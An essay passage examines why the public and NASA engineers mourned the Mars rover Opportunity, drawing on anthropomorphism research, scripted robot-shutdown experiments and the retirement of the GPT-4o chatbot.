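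In *On Seeing Human* (2007), Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo argued that anthropomorphism, or attributing human traits to things that aren't human, depends on three factors. The first is knowledge. People understand humans best, so they use humans as a model for an unfamiliar thing unless they know how it works. The other two are the need to explain and predict what the thing will do, and the wish for company.

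Opportunity had few of the cues in Reeves and Nass's theory. It never spoke to or answered anyone, and the only human thing about it was its role as a field geologist. Jibo, one of the home robots in the study of farewell tweets, talked to its owners and announced its own shutdown. Yet people addressed Opportunity more readily. In tweets containing "you", the word referred to the robot 73% of the time for Opportunity, but only 22% of the time (8 of 36 tweets) for Jibo. Carter and colleagues concluded that their results could not support the early view that people treat robots much as they treat each other.

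That counts against the strong version of the theory, but a weaker automatic response could still exist. A year after Curiosity landed, NASA engineers made it play "Happy Birthday" by vibrating a part that normally shakes soil samples. The video had more than 1.2 million views by the time of WHYY's *Is NASA's Curiosity rover lonely on Mars?* (2019), and one viewer commented, "It's literally an inanimate object, why am I still crying?" The viewer cried despite knowing the rover was an object, which is close to what Reeves and Nass described. But the tune had no words. People were upset by the idea of a birthday spent alone on an empty planet, and it took some imagination to see the situation that way. An automatic response also explains a sudden tear better than it explains a twelve-panel comic or a tattoo, both of which take planning.

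### The engineers' bond with the rover

The people who ran Opportunity humanised it, which is a problem for the second theory. If knowing how a machine works makes people less likely to humanise it, the rover's engineers should have done so least. In June 2018 Callas, the project manager, told Rayl that the team had "a tight emotional, anthropomorphized bond" with it. The same month, Bill Nelson, the mission's chief engineer, said Opportunity was like a family member: "We don't talk about it—we talk about her." Electronic Design, a trade magazine, repeated his remark in its article on the mourning.

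Jake Matijevic, who had helped develop the rovers, called Opportunity "Little Miss Perfect". Herman, the power lead, checked on it every day and planned lunches, doctor's appointments and even the birth of her child around its schedule and the Martian seasons. When the mission ended, she told Rayl that part of her felt "like there's been a death in the family". The team played Billie Holiday's "I'll Be Seeing You" during the final commands. Tanya Harrison, a planetary scientist who was there, told WHYY that everyone watched a small screen for a signal, as if looking for a heartbeat on a monitor.

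Other trained operators talk this way. Soldiers describe bomb-disposal robots as "injured" or say they "died", according to *Understanding the neural mechanisms of empathy toward robots to shape future applications*.

Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo's theory is consistent with all this, because its other two factors had the opposite effect. The engineers, who could not see Opportunity and had to work from telemetry, had the greatest need to predict what it would do. They had also spent years in daily contact with it. Scott Maxwell drove both rovers for nine years. In a tweet quoted by Tufts Observer, he listed what had happened to him in that time: his cat and his father died, he divorced, and he met the woman he would marry. "Through all the ups and downs, Opportunity was there," he wrote.

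If the team had been detached, the theory could have explained that just as easily by giving more weight to knowledge. Nobody measured the three factors in the engineers or the public, so the case is a weak test of the theory. Carter and colleagues suggested comparing tweets by people in different professions, which would be a better test, but nobody seems to have done it.

Vertesi, a sociologist, observed the team's bond with the rover during long periods of fieldwork. According to Holland's summary, her *Seeing like a Rover* (2012) describes how the scientists moved and twisted their own bodies to mimic the rover and understand what it could do. This is nearly the reverse of anthropomorphism, since the scientists were imagining themselves as the rover. The mimicry would also have helped them plan movements, such as reaching for a rock with the rover's arm.

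Expertise may affect what people believe about a machine more than how they feel or talk about it. Ryan Anderson, a scientist on the mission, wrote in the earth-science magazine Eos in March 2019 that nobody loved the rovers more than the team, but he mourned them "not because they were alive in any real sense". He compared his sadness to a graduation, or to closing the door of a childhood home for the last time. Herman also made a comparison, saying the loss was "like" a death in the family, and in the same interview she was proud that no broken part or programming error had ended the mission. Both seem to have understood that Opportunity was a machine. If the theory is about beliefs, its prediction for experts may well be right.

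### How the public came to know a character

Anderson thought it was almost impossible not to humanise the rovers. They were about the size of a person, with a mast like a head, cameras like eyes, and an arm. Most people didn't see the commands from Earth, so the rovers seemed to be exploring by themselves. The Tufts Observer added that Opportunity looks a lot like WALL-E, the robot audiences already loved from Pixar's 2008 film.

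Fans had started giving the rovers personalities before that film. Anderson recalled that someone made Myspace pages for them as teenage girls, with Opportunity as a goth and Spirit in pink sparkles and rainbows. Discover's *NASA, we R go 4 tweeting* described the pair as sisters "sniping at one another a bit", but cited the pages as an example of NASA's own good work online. Anderson's version is more likely, since he was on the mission and gave the pages as an example of what the public did.

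The rovers also had a voice on Twitter, through a shared account. (Electronic Design wrongly says Opportunity had its own.) Universe Today's *Opportunity Twitters Self Portrait* announced that the rovers were "now tweeting". The article is undated, but it says both rovers had passed 1,600 sols, which places it in the second half of 2008. An early tweet reported that Spirit's solar energy had risen from 235 to 245 watt-hours. Followers were therefore getting power readings as personal news from a rover a decade before Margolis wrote his thread.

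NASA had already written in the first person as Phoenix, a lander that reached Mars in 2008. According to Vertesi, one press officer wrote all its tweets and answered questions in its voice. When a man in Argentina asked what powered the lander's oven, he got a reply beginning "I'm solar powered". After Phoenix froze that November, people posted poems and condolences. Vertesi puts the number of mourners at more than 40,000, but that was roughly how many followers the account had, and they can't all have grieved. *Wired* magazine received almost 1,000 entries when it asked for an epitaph, which is a firmer figure, although it was offering NASA merchandise as a prize.

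NASA has continued to tweet in the voice of its spacecraft. In December 2022, its staff wrote as the InSight lander, whose solar panels had gradually become covered in dust, that its power was very low and the attached picture might be the last it could send. The tweet clearly resembles Margolis's line, but that doesn't show NASA copied him, because there are few other facts to write about when a solar-powered lander is losing power.

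### What the first person may have added

Horstmann and colleagues tested what happens when a robot asks people not to switch it off. Their 85 participants, nearly all students, each spent about ten minutes planning a week and playing a question-and-answer game with Nao, a small humanoid robot. An experimenter then told each participant over a loudspeaker that they could switch the robot off if they liked. For 43 participants, Nao begged them not to, adding, "I am scared that it will not brighten up again!" For the other 42, it said nothing. The researchers had scripted the plea, just as Margolis had written the rover's sentence, and both happen to be about the dark.

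Thirteen of the 43 people whose robot pleaded left it on, compared with one of the 42 whose robot did not plead. Those who switched it off hesitated for an average of 10.0 seconds after a plea and 4.7 seconds without one. After a plea, people whose robot had chatted and joked took 6.2 seconds on average, while those whose robot had been businesslike took 14.4, perhaps because the sudden emotion surprised them.

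The plea clearly made a difference, but 70% of the people who heard it still switched the robot off. Of those who left it on, some felt sorry for it, while others were curious about what it would do next or worried about pressing something wrong. The plea had little effect on how long people who strongly disliked robots hesitated, which suggests that the response isn't fully automatic. It seemed to slow down people who were keen on technology more than people who weren't, although the evidence for that difference was weak (p = 0.077). Being keen on technology isn't the same as being an expert in it, but this result is more consistent with the rover team's grief than with the idea that technical people are immune to such feelings.

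In a newer study, participants only read about the robot, as the public did with Opportunity. *When a feature becomes a bug* (Hromatko, Tonković and colleagues, 2026) gave 519 people a story in which the maker of their home robot asks them to reset it because of a possibly dangerous fault. The reset would erase the robot's memories, and the robot pleads against it. Each participant saw one of six faces for the robot, from fully human to plainly mechanical, and rated their willingness to reset it from 0 to 10.

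The face made no clear difference to that decision. People who generally attribute minds to animals, objects and natural phenomena were only slightly less willing to reset the robot, with each extra point on a ten-point questionnaire lowering willingness by about a third of a point. Empathy predicted how uncomfortable people expected to feel, but not how willing they were to reset the robot. Average willingness was about 8.4 and average discomfort about 3.8, calculated from the sums of squares in the results tables. So most people would have reset a pleading robot and felt moderately bad about it. Because every participant read the plea, the study can't show how much it mattered.

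Neither experiment applies very well to Opportunity. Both measured whether people were reluctant to end something themselves, while the rover's mourners had no such choice and learned of the loss afterwards. Nao's plea also included a voice, a stated fear and a request. "My battery is low and it's getting dark" contains no request, and readers have to infer any fear.

When Oberlender and Erel's silent robotic arm cut out suddenly rather than folding up first, 17 of 20 students spoke of death, although it lost power completely either way. So the way a machine stops can change what people think has happened to it, even without words. But those students were sitting about half a metre from the arm. Nobody saw Opportunity stop, and Margolis's sentence helped people imagine it. The present tense of "It's getting dark" places the reader on Mars on the last day, and "my" presents the rover as someone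 to worry about.

The claim that the first-person wording deepened people's grief is plausible but seems to be untested. An experiment could show separate groups the line, the same facts with "its battery", or just the measurements, and compare their reactions. Jibo is a reason for caution, since the robot gave its own first-person farewell and did not get the kind of response Opportunity did.

### Was the grief misplaced?

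Brian Phillips argued both against and for the mourning in The Ringer's *An Ode to Opportunity*. In the case against, he called the rover "a camera on a skateboard" with no feelings and said it was obscene to grieve for an instrument while ignoring human suffering. The roboticist Christoph Bartneck made a related point about robots in general in Popular Science's *Humans have a hard time 'killing' robots*: "The robots of today do not care."

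Calling Opportunity "remote-controlled" is slightly inaccurate, because the team sent it plans in advance and its computer could handle a power failure without help. The objection still holds, because a thermostat also acts without help and nobody supposes that it suffers. There is no good reason to think Opportunity felt anything in the storm, so anyone who grieved because they thought it was frightened and alone was mistaken.

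One answer is that people were really honouring the engineers and the exploration. An admiring writer for Electronic Design saw the rover as proof that people can keep a machine working on another planet for nearly 15 years, even as consumers complain that appliances don't last. Scientific American's *Goodnight Opportunity* called the rover "her" and thanked "the human team that kept her alive" in the same passage. The scientists' eulogies in Astronomy's *NASA's Opportunity rover is dead* were about craters and the careers the mission had inspired.

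This is true of many people but probably not of most who wrote to the rover, since tweets that used "you" addressed Opportunity far more often than NASA. Vertesi had also noticed that when a spacecraft seems to act and speak for itself, the people who make it work "seem to disappear and become invisible". Margolis's line has the same effect because it leaves out the engineers who scheduled the reading it describes and the people at JPL who interpreted it.

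A better reply is that many mourners knew they were grieving for a machine. One person in Carter and colleagues' collection wrote that humans can't help bonding with inanimate objects, and then thanked the rover's team anyway. Phillips's sentimental half compares Oppy with Jane Eyre, because readers cry over her without believing that she exists and nobody tells them to stop. The sceptical half answers that someone who knows about an error should try not to make it. But neither crying over a novel nor missing a rover is an error, because neither requires a false belief.

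The complaint about human suffering holds only if sadness about Opportunity reduced concern for people, and Phillips offers no evidence that it did. Saying goodbye on Twitter takes very little time. The mourning may even have had a practical benefit, since Harrison told WHYY that public interest strongly influences what NASA funds. But Tufts Observer argued that humanising spacecraft helps people forget their cost, which was $400 million for Opportunity.

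Phillips's strongest argument against the mourning was his 2019 warning that technology companies would exploit people's readiness to treat machines as alive, and that indulging this readiness over a rover was poor preparation for that. His prediction about companies has held up better than his claim about mourning. Companies now sell systems that people can become attached to by talking to them, but nobody has shown that people who mourned Opportunity became easier to manipulate.

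OpenAI withdrew one of these, the chatbot model GPT-4o, in 2025, brought it back after users protested, and later retired it. The language of death came easily here too, as in the title *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*. But GPT-4o had the cues that Opportunity lacked. It used language, it answered, and it often filled a role that a friend or colleague might have filled, so Reeves and Nass's theory suits it much better. Its users had talked with it themselves, and it had produced its own first-person sentences in reply to theirs. Opportunity's only famous sentence came from a reporter. (A chatbot's sentences aren't proof of feelings either, since it learned to write them from human text.)

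Unlike Opportunity's mourners, almost none of whom had ever used the rover, GPT-4o's users lost a tool they had been using, so their protests probably mixed attachment with ordinary annoyance at losing it. They could also complain to a company, which reversed its decision for a while, whereas Opportunity was lost to a dust storm.
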